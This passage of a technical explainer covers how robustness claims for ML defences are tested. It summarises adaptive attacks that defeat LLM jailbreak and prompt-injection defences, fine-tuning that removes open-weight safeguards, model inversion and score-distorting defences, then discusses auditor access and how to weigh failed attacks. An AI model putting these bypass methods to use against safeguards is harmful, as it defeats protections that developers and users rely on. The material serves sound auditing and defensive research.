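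For an image classifier, such a result would be a warning sign, because an unlimited attack should always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, recognised this pattern but caution that the rule may not carry over directly to language models. They made a few simple changes to the attack and did not tune them.

| Embedding-space attack | Success, Mistral | Success, Llama 3 |
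|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Improved optimisation and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with several answers per request | 100% | 100% |

This looks more like an underpowered test than gradient masking. The improved attack still followed gradients through the defended model, and Schwinn and Geisler had found the original attack very sensitive to its step size. Part of the final increase also comes from generating several answers, which gives each attack more chances to succeed.

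An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, so the figures also depend on its accuracy. Schwinn and Geisler found one mistake among 20 answers it had counted as successes and three among 20 it had counted as failures, so its errors probably did not inflate the attack's measured success.

The new attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three language models without circuit breakers. The defence gave no measurable protection in this test, though two success rates of 100% don't rule out a difference in how much effort the models took to break.

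Schwinn and Geisler call embedding-space attacks an unrealistically strong threat model for proprietary systems, whose users can send only text. The attacks matter mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also recommend the attacks as a sanity check on claims of high robustness. The distinction between embedding-space and text attacks mattered little for circuit breakers, because Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate with a text-only attack.

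### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including circuit breakers. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, and others to stop prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero. Nasr and colleagues used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a competition with over 500 human participants to attack the defences. For each defence, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work.

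| Approach | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
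| A check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| A check that the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON | 95% |

Fixed tests explain much of the difference from the original results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. A fixed set of attacks mostly measures whether a defence handles those attacks, and a developer who has trained the defence on similar ones should expect a low success rate.

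An adaptive search that used no knowledge of the MELON defence succeeded against it 76% of the time, and full knowledge of how MELON works raised this to 95%. Secrecy therefore accounted for only a small part of MELON's apparent robustness.

Gradient attacks on text are unreliable but can still be useful. One succeeded 96% of the time against the RPO defense, almost as often as an attack using reinforcement learning. Once someone has checked the outputs, an auditor can accept such a success as evidence that the defense is vulnerable. A failure would have been little evidence of robustness, because the attack itself is unreliable.

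On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, 100%. The program had therefore missed attacks that people could find. A typical person wouldn't necessarily do better than the program, because the human figure combines the attempts of many people.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the benchmarks differ. They gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and they say detectors can still be useful against unsophisticated attacks. The results show that the near-zero figures don't measure worst-case robustness, but they don't show how often the defences masked gradients, since most of the successful attacks didn't use gradients.

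### When the attacker changes the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it by training it further on new examples. An attacker who does this changes the model's parameters θ instead of its input. Parameters are numbers that can change by tiny amounts, so the difficulty with discrete words disappears. Masking can still occur, however. A small change to the parameters might be enough to remove a safeguard, but the loss around their released values may be so flat or uneven that fine-tuning does not find that change.

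Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A developer can only hope to make this expensive. If c(a) is what it costs to remove the safeguard with attack a, the true resistance is

min over a of c(a)

Testers only know how much effort is needed for the attacks they have tried. The least effort that a successful attack took is therefore an upper bound on the true resistance, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If every attack failed, the testers have no such bound to report.

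### Tamper-resistant training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a training method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) to raise this cost. They first give the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by disrupting its knowledge of dangerous biology. They then repeatedly simulate a fine-tuning attack of 64 steps and adjust the original weights so that the safeguard survives it:

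min over θ of λ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L_TR is low if the safeguard still holds, and L_retain is low if the model keeps its other abilities. λ sets the balance between the two terms. This is adversarial training in which the attack changes the weights instead of the input.

For dangerous knowledge, TAR's stated aim is "to flatten the adversary's loss at a high value". A flat loss also stopped PGD on the scaled-weights classifier, although that classifier was no more robust than the original. An auditor therefore has to check whether TAR has made the knowledge hard to recover by any method, or has only slowed down the kind of fine-tuning it simulates.

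Tamirisa and colleagues tested their models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% |

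The improvement over earlier methods is large, although TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. But the figures after attacks are averages over all the attacks, and a real attacker would use the one that works best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied when the attack changed only a small set of weights, or used some learning rates (step sizes for fine-tuning) that were not part of training. One kind of attack brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions back to 58.7%, but only to 29.7% after they added a short version of it to the simulated attacks.

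When the simulated attacks used in training had fewer than 64 steps, the attacker's loss in the real tests stayed flat for a shorter time before falling. This result would be expected if TAR mainly delays fine-tuning, but it doesn't prove that an attack requiring much less compute exists.

### How small changes reversed the verdict

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this claim and one for RepNoise. RepNoise, a method by Rosati and colleagues, pushes a model's representations of harmful material towards random noise. Qi, Wei and colleagues mostly used attacks that the developers had claimed their methods could resist, but the results could change drastically when they altered the random order of the training examples,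 the fine-tuning software, its configuration, or the template for the test questions.

A re-evaluation of RepNoise began with the developers' own model, code, data and settings. It changed only the order of the fine-tuning data, which the original code had not shuffled, and repeated the attack with five random seeds. Changing the seed was sometimes enough to make the defence fail. The original test contained no randomness, so an auditor who repeated it exactly would have got the same reassuring result every time.

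As with the logit-pairing models, the number of attempts matters, and five failures out of five are still thin evidence.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and traced part of the problem to a software fault. A data-loading component had ignored the random seeds they chose, so their test attacks used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. They also found that one training dataset contained some of the material the model was supposed to forget, and they trained new models without it. In the current version of their paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. The loss stays flat for 500 steps across different data orders but varies at 1,000.

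### Broader tests and missing reports

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models under the same conditions, using nine attacks and searching for effective settings for each combination of model and attack. The researchers scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model, including versions with circuit breakers and TAR, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack.

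TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's score for general ability before any attack was 0.18 with TAR and about 0.45 without it. *TamperBench* measures whether models refuse harmful requests, so it does not directly test the main claim for TAR, which concerns dangerous knowledge.

Another experiment shows how much a defence's measured success depends on the strength of the attack. Under a deliberately weakened attack, a defence called Booster lowered one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences in this experiment scored at least 0.82. A developer who ran only the weak attack could have reported near-complete success.

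The tester's optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, can also weaken an attack. *DETER* (2026) notes that fine-tuning is less effective if its optimiser differs from the one used in the original training, so its tests use the original optimiser. *DETER* also chooses the learning rate separately for each model and confirms that the next lower and next higher rates work less well, because otherwise the best rate might lie outside the range tested.

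Some newer defences do well when their own developers vary these choices. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports attack success of 2% to 6% in a test that varied the optimiser. That is better evidence than a test of a single configuration, but TAR's early results also came from its developers and covered many configurations. A fine-tuning test leaves out other ways to attack a model, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) argues that simple attacks can defeat this kind of defence.

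Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the original training data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). A better search cannot uncover knowledge the model never learned, so the attacker has to supply it. Casper and colleagues conclude from current research that filtering can work for whole fields of science but does not produce durable safeguards for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. The result also depends on how well developers filter, and they often do not publish how much data they removed.

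Few developers of open-weight models seem to publish thorough tests of what their models can do once someone removes the safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers ran comprehensive tests of this kind. It also reports that Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Hossain and colleagues (2026) still describe testing only the unmodified model as common. Developers may have run tests without publishing them. But they cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so a test that reveals the problem after that cannot prevent copies from spreading.

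### Reconstructing private training data

A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct recognisable training data from a trained model. Suppose a company trains a network to recognise its employees' faces. An attacker with a copy of the network can use a generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a face, and look for the z whose picture the network T most confidently identifies as employee c:

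min over z of ℓ(T(G(z)), c)

The attacker follows the gradient of this loss through both networks. If the search fails, the network may protect its training data well, or the gradients may have been misleading. Measured leakage is therefore a lower bound on the true leakage.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that researchers had often judged defences using one attack with a fixed loss and step size, even when the defence changed the gradients. Smith and colleagues used the same trained models and generator, but tried other losses and made the step size ten times larger. The table shows the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person, for one type of network and the FaceScrub dataset of faces.

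| Model | Fixed attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |

The fixed attack made NegLS look the most private of these models, but under the strongest attack NegLS leaked more than MID and TL-DMI. A company that chose its defence by the published test could have picked a less private one.

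NegLS comes closest to gradient masking, since it directly suppresses the gradients that the attack uses. One of the new losses counters the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target person's score is p − 1, where p is the probability that the network gives to that person, so it approaches zero as p approaches 1. The new loss replaces the 1 in this formula with a number close to 1.05, which keeps the gradient at about −0.05 even when the network is almost certain.

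The undefended model also leaked more under the new attacks, so masking cannot explain the whole increase. Part of the increase occurred because the fixed attack was too weak against every model. Across all the models on FaceScrub, leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The factor for the undefended model was only 1.18, but its leakage started at 82.3% and had little room to rise, so comparing the factors exaggerates the role of the defences.

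The classifier that scores the reconstructions can also give misleading results. Smith and colleagues rescored the same pictures with an adversarially trained classifier. For one adversarially trained target model, the share recognised as the right person rose from 43.0% to 90.1%. Neither classifier is certain to agree with a human observer, so a privacy test needs more than one scorer and more than one attack.

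Models that were more robust to adversarial examples also tended to leak more when tested with the stronger attacks and the second scorer. An earlier formula, based on three defences, predicted leakage from a model's ordinary and robust accuracy. It fitted the wider set of models poorly under the standard test (a pseudo-R² of 0.317, where 1 is a perfect fit) and much better under the new one (0.740). Smith and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on features that people can see, which makes recognisable faces easier to reconstruct. If they are right, a developer who makes a face-recognition model more robust may also make its training data easier to extract, and a claim that a model is both robust and private needs an especially strong test.

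## What access an external auditor needs

An auditor who suspects that a developer's test was too weak needs enough access to the model to run a stronger one. The table shows four levels of access, each including those above it.

| Access | Tests it adds | Masking it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | label-only attacks, transfer attacks, submitting the same picture repeatedly | a claim higher than the accuracy the auditor measures | why an attack failed |
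| Output scores | Square Attack, gradients estimated from differences in scores | rounding, random choices and very unstable scores | smooth gradients that point the wrong way, and false scores |
| Weights and gradients | PGD, the full AutoAttack, the binarization test | gradient attacks that do worse than black-box ones | masking in any step the developer leaves out |
| Full system, with preprocessing code and training record | BPDA, EOT, removing components one at a time, attacks on checkpoints | which component or training choice causes the masking | adversarial examples that no known attack finds |

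### From final answers to the full system

An auditor who sees only the filter's final answers can still refute the developer's claim. If a transfer attack fools the filter on 100 of the 620 surviving pictures, robust accuracy is at most 52%. That result would also be a warning sign of masking, because the developer's white-box attack missed adversarial examples that an attacker with less information can find. If the transfer attack fails, the auditor learns little. Label-only attacks are an alternative, but they are slow. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that they need thousands of queries to succeed at a substantial rate, compared with dozens for attacks that use scores.

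An auditor who can see output scores can check directly for some kinds of masking. If a model's input filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10, the model's scores stay exactly the same while the auditor raises one value from 95 to 104, and may jump at 105. Probabilities of exactly 1 suggest that the cross-entropy gradient has vanished. Imbalanced gradients produce neither of these signs, because the scores can still change smoothly.

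A black-box result is also hard to interpret on its own, because black-box attacks are usually weaker than white-box ones. Suppose the filter's accuracy is 58% under Square Attack, a black-box attack. If its accuracy is 50% under PGD, a white-box attack, then PGD is the stronger attack, as usual. If its accuracy is 62% under PGD, then PGD is the weaker attack, and the filter may be masking its gradients. An auditor who can run only Square Attack measures 58% in both cases. The developer could supply the PGD figure, but the auditor would have to trust that the developer ran the attack properly and on the same pictures.

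With the weights, the auditor can run both kinds of attack and choose the loss. However, the filter may include more than the classifier. If the developer does not provide a preprocessing step, the auditor can break the classifier and still not know how the filter would respond to the same pictures.

An external auditor needs the preprocessing code, the training record and the checkpoints. The preprocessing code can reveal errors unrelated to the model's design, as it did for Sarkar and colleagues' defence. The training record shows which attack the developer trained against, and the checkpoints show whether the model collapsed during training.

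### Defences that distort the scores

Some defences are designed to mislead black-box attacks. Score-based attacks usually search for inputs that lower the margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Square Attack, for instance, keeps a random change only if the margin falls. A defender can therefore stop the attack by reporting a false margin.

Chen and colleagues built a module that does this after the model has classified the picture. The simpler version divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each one. For a true margin m between 0 and 6,

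reported margin = 6 − m

Suppose the true margin is 5 and the attacker finds a change that lowers it to 4. The reported margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attacker discards a useful change. The module does not change which class has the highest score, so the same adversarial examples still work. It also adjusts the scores to make the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, which is useful to ordinary users.

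The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Distorted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 87.02% | 94.84% |
| Square Attack, 100 queries | 39.38% | 78.30% | 81.36% |
| Square Attack, 2,500 queries | 0.09% | 67.44% | 80.59% |

The module appears to beat adversarial training without reducing ordinary accuracy. But Chen and colleagues designed it to protect a live service whose attackers see only scores. They acknowledge that it does not improve worst-case robustness and would misleadingly raise a model's AutoAttack result. It also does not stop transfer attacks or label-only attacks.

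An attacker who guesses what the module does can search in the opposite direction. This lowered accuracy after 100 queries from 81.36% to 57.31%. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, in which the reported margin follows a sine wave around the true one. It kept at least 76.41% accuracy under the two adapted attacks they tried.

In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) weakened this version too. Their attack lowers the reported margin until it gets stuck, then raises it until it gets stuck again, and repeats. They also proposed their own defence, in which the reported margin jumps between two branches so that neither direction is reliable. They tested all three defences on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the undefended network classified correctly, with a budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries per picture. The table gives the accuracy of one network, RegNet-Y.

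| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Chen, reversed margin | Chen, sine wave | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Changes direction when stuck | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Sometimes accepts a worse picture | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result, 66.3%, but this is little evidence that the defence works because the attack behind the figure is weak. With no defence distorting the scores, that attack still left the network with 61.5% accuracy, while the ordinary attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 3.1%.

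### Gradient Confusion

A defence from October 2026 adapts the distortion to each picture. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, start from the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, which an attacker tries to reduce. If f is the true gap and f̃ is the gap in the reported probabilities, the defence looks for reported probabilities p̃ that minimise

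∇ₓf · ∇ₓf̃, subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ ξ

The product falls as the angle between the two gradients grows, so an attacker who estimates the gradient from the reported scores moves in a poor direction. The limit ξ keeps the reported probabilities close to the true ones, p, and a final correction keeps the top class the same. The defence is deterministic, so an attacker cannot recover the true scores by repeating a query and averaging the results.

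Javeri and colleagues allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 87.76% to 4.15% under a Euclidean limit, and from 99.38% to 30.71% under an ℓ∞ limit. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change. On ImageNet, the defence cut the ℓ∞ attack's success rate against a vision transformer from 97.90% to 33.83%, but the sine-wave defence lowered it further, to 26.74%.

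The tests with two adapted attacks are less convincing. One attack averages ten answers, which helps against a random defence but not against one that always gives the same answer. The other exploits patterns in the defence by reversing direction when it stops making progress, and it succeeded against the transformer 30.12% of the time. The ordinary ℓ∞ attack had already succeeded 33.83% of the time against the same network, yet Javeri and colleagues treat the 30.12% result as the worst case.

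It is also unclear why the defence works so well. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the gradient implied by the reported scores was on average only 25° to 28° from the true gradient. Javeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a random search misjudges whether a step helps. For very small steps and an angle of 27°, the bound is 27/180, or 15%. They argue that such errors add up over many steps, but concede that their measurements do not establish the cause.

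The distortion also harms users who rely on the scores. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the reported probabilities differed from the true ones by an average of 0.58 out of a possible 2. That is twice the average for the sine-wave defence and above the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues had set.

None of these defences is meant to change the top class, so a label-only attack gets the same answers as it would from the undefended model. Javeri and colleagues' main experiments do not include such an attack. An auditor who has the weights can also bypass the module and attack the network underneath. The auditor most likely to be misled sees only scores, runs Square Attack because it doesn't depend on gradients, and mistakes its failure for robustness. If the model also masks its gradients, white-box and black-box attacks can both fail, and comparing them will not reveal the problem.

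### Rate limits and undisclosed filters

A limit on queries can mislead an auditor even when the scores are accurate. The undefended CIFAR-10 network that Chen and colleagues tested kept 39.38% accuracy after 100 queries per picture and 0.09% after 2,500. An auditor whose account allowed only 100 would credit it with robustness it doesn't have. Rate limits can also make an audit impractically slow. At 5,000 queries per picture, Square Attack needs up to 5 million queries for the filter's 1,000 test pictures, which would take up to 58 days at one query per second.

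Undisclosed filters cause a similar problem. A service might compare each upload with earlier ones and block an account that sends many nearly identical pictures. The auditor would see the attack fail without knowing whether the classifier had resisted it or the service had stopped answering normally. A real attacker might avoid the block by using many accounts.

The developer may count query limits, blocking and altered scores as part of the service's security. But the claim of 62% robust accuracy at 8/255 is about the classifier, so to test it the auditor needs a copy of the system without these measures. The auditor can test the complete service separately.

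### The argument for more than black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for wider access. It distinguishes black-box access from grey-box access, which reveals some internal information such as probabilities, and from white-box access, which includes weights, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. It also introduces "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

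One argument against relying on black-box access is that auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses bias the result. With black-box access, they also cannot test a system's parts separately, including filters on its inputs and outputs. If the developer knows what the auditors will ask, it can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

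White-box access addresses several of these problems. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones, since they use many queries to estimate a gradient that an auditor with the weights could compute directly. They conclude that white-box audits find more problems even in systems that the public will use only as a black box. Outside-the-box information helps auditors choose their tests and trace failures to their source.

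Gradient masking complicates one part of this argument, because an exact gradient can be less useful than a rough estimate taken over a wider area, as with the rounding filter. White-box access helps because an auditor can run additional tests as well as all the black-box ones. An auditor who replaced the black-box Square Attack with the gradient-based PGD could learn less about the model. Casper and colleagues recognise that the two kinds of attack find different failures and recommend combining them.

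*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access. It argues that such access is the minimum for an informative audit, carries less risk than stronger forms, and works for any kind of model. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is true of the inputs an auditor tries, if the auditor and the public get the same system. The guarantee doesn't cover the inputs that a misled attack never reached, which are the ones that matter for a robustness claim.

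The two papers are compatible, because access can be necessary without being sufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more access. One such case is a claim of robustness against white-box attackers, which nobody can test properly without white-box access.

### The case against wide access

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving an auditor access. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards or sell it to a competitor. Code and training records can contain trade secrets. A successful audit also produces working attacks. If someone leaked the altered pictures that fooled the upload filter, users could submit them immediately, and some might also fool other companies' filters.

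Casper and colleagues note that even if a developer withholds the weights, an auditor could reconstruct parameters from some other information, such as the products of weights and internal signals. But sharing a small part of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous. They therefore suggest a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

Developers already accept similar risks from their own staff, who know how the models work and may later join a competitor. Casper and colleagues think auditors could pose a comparable or smaller risk under the right rules. Financial auditing already has such rules, including confidentiality clauses, agreed terms for each audit and legal bans on conflicts of interest. But AI auditing had no widely adopted norms when they wrote in January 2024.

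### Supervised access

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let auditors work with a model without taking it away:

- Through a remote interface, auditors run their own white-box tests on the developer's servers but cannot copy the parameters. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access".
- Auditors get a mock model and mock data, develop their tests on these, and send the finished tests to the developer to run on the real system.
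- Auditors work at the developer's premises in a secure research environment. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

A remote interface that returned only the cross-entropy gradient would be useless for auditing a model with defensive distillation, because that gradient is zero. To check for gradient masking, the auditor has to be able to choose the loss, replace a step in the backward pass, fix or average the random choices, and retrain the final layer. Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface complete, flexible and secure enough for auditing is still an open research problem.

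A mock model is useful for finding programming errors, but it may not mask its gradients the same way as the real one, since changing only the random seed can affect whether training produces a robust model. An auditor would therefore need to send a test, study why it failed on the real model, and send another, probably many times.

On-site access suits this kind of audit best because the auditor can change the attack after every failure. It costs more, and the developer still has to provide a working system. Athalye and colleagues found that rebuilding a defence can take far longer than attacking it, so an auditor with two weeks and no running code might never reach the attack. Casper and colleagues also note that using the developer's code is far more efficient than rebuilding everything.

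An agreement that gives the auditor "white-box access" can therefore still leave out something essential. For the upload filter, the auditor should ask for these terms in writing:

- the exact weights and preprocessing code that the website will use;
- gradients of any loss the auditor chooses, and scores from before any post-processing;
- control over random choices, and permission to remove or replace components;
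- the training settings, checkpoints and code for the developer's own attacks;
- enough queries, computing power and time to design another attack after the first one fails.

### What the arrangements of 2026 provide

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

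The external auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That clause does not mention weights, gradients, source code or time for adaptive testing. It could also allow a narrow audit, in which the auditor confirms that the upload filter is switched on, that it checks every picture and that staff respond to its alerts, without testing whether an altered picture gets through.

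Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could include terms of access for auditors. The accord also states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

Embedded evaluators could have much closer access to a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI. But being embedded doesn't determine what evaluators may run. An evaluator working inside the company might have the full system and months to attack it, or only the interface that customers use. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent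 Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

An auditor working under Illinois SB 315, or any other statute, should check that it expressly grants a right to gradients, source code and testing time, because a duty to undergo an audit does not by itself create that right. Audit laws can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but apparently did little to change employers' practices.

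If neither law nor contract secures enough access, the auditor can still disclose what access was missing. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditors' access and methods. If the upload filter's auditor could see only scores and make only 100 queries per picture, the report should state both limits next to the measured accuracy and list the tests the auditor could not run.

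## What a safety case reviewer can infer from a failed attack

A safety case reviewer usually runs no attacks and has to judge from other people's results whether a claim holds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment. For the upload filter, validity depends mainly on whether a failed attack justifies inferring that the model is robust.

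### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the developer's argument runs as follows:

1. Testers ran strong attacks on the filter within the budget of 8/255.
2. The attacks failed on 620 of the 1,000 test pictures.
3. If those pictures had adversarial examples within the budget, the attacks would have found them.
4. Therefore the filter is robust on those pictures, and its robust accuracy is 62%.

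The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The developer can document the first two with code, logs and saved results. A log of a failed attack can't establish the third premise, because that premise is about what the attacks would have done if the filter had been vulnerable.

Gradient masking makes the third premise false and can leave the first two true. The word "strong" in the first premise can obscure this. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that an attack's strength depends on the defence it is used against. PGD fools an ordinary network on nearly every image, but against the scaled-weights classifier it cannot move from its starting point.

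If an independent auditor reruns the attack and gets 62% again, the first two premises become more certain. The rerun rules out invented figures and copying errors. It doesn't support the third premise, because anything that made the developer's attack miss adversarial examples will affect the auditor's copy in the same way.

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the default assumption about any defence should be that it isn't robust. On that view, the developer has to provide evidence for the third premise, and the reviewer can reject the claim without finding an adversarial example.

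### The inference in numbers

Suppose 100 defences are reviewed, 20 of them are about as robust as their developers claim, and an attack fails on 95% of those 20. It succeeds on the other 5% because of testing problems, such as a tester accidentally exceeding the budget or drawing an unlucky sample of pictures. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness the less often the attack also fails on the other 80 defences.

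| Attack | Robust defences that survive | Non-robust defences that survive | Chance that a survivor is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on half of non-robust models | 19 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 19/59, or 32% |
| Fails on 5% of non-robust models | 19 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 19/23, or 83% |

If q is the chance that the attack fails on a non-robust model, the general formula is

P(robust | attack failed) = (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + q × 0.8)

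If the attack misses half of non-robust models (q = 50%), its failure raises the probability that the filter is robust only from 20% to 32%, so the filter is still probably less robust than the developer claims. For its failure to raise the probability to 95%, the attack would have to miss only about one non-robust model in 80 (q ≈ 1.25%).

A reviewer who counts repetitions as new evidence will overestimate the probability that the model is robust. In the formula, a failure of the weaker attack multiplies the odds of robustness by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. A reviewer who treated the developer's test and four identical reruns as five independent results would multiply the odds by 1.9 five times and get 86%. The correct figure is still 32%, since a model that survives the first run because of masking will also survive the other four.

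A different attack can add evidence. Suppose a second attack breaks 80% of the non-robust models that survived the first, and fails on 95% of the robust ones. If it also fails on the filter, the probability that the filter is robust rises from 32% to 69%.

In practice nobody knows q exactly, and the binarization test doesn't measure it. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack finds a planted example in one modified model, while q is the share of non-robust models that the attack misses. An attack that reaches the pass mark of 0.95 therefore can't be assumed to miss only 5% of non-robust models. A low score is a good reason to assume that q is high, but a reviewer can't conclude from a high score that q is low.

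### Where the starting figure comes from

The 20% is illustrative, but it is close to the result for the ICLR 2018 defences, where the claims for two of nine methods (22%) survived. Athalye and colleagues chose those methods by fixed criteria from a single conference, so selection distorts this count less than most. But the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 60%, and the answer changes greatly over that range.

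| Starting chance of robustness | After an attack that misses half of non-robust models | After an attack that misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 37% |
| 20% | 32% | 83% |
| 60% | 74% | 97% |

Other re-evaluations are less useful for this purpose. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all 13 defences they examined, but had chosen those defences to illustrate different ideas. Other researchers had already broken at least nine of the 13 defences that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, so weak defences are probably over-represented in that sample. Researchers are also more likely to publish a successful attack than a failed one, which makes defences look worse than they are. On the other hand, a later re-evaluation may disprove a claim that survived an earlier one.

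The starting chance also depends on what "robust" means. For 36 of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy under AutoAttack was within 10 percentage points of what the developer claimed. If the reviewer only needs the claim to be right to within 10 points, these results suggest a starting chance of up to 73% that it is.

The type of defence should also affect the starting figure. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences had held up, and that adversarial training and its variants were the only ones to do so without a proof of robustness. The reviewer can therefore start with a higher figure for a filter trained with multi-step PGD than for one that relies on a new kind of preprocessing.

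A reviewer can also make the subtler mistake of counting the developer's own test twice. The developers of the nine ICLR methods had all attacked their defences before publication and reported robustness, so the 22% is already the chance that a defence is robust given that it passed its developer's own test. A reviewer who starts from that figure should update it only on evidence those developers didn't have, such as an auditor's adaptive attack.

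### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Some evidence of robustness doesn't rely on attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, describes randomised smoothing and formal verification as two ways to prove robustness.

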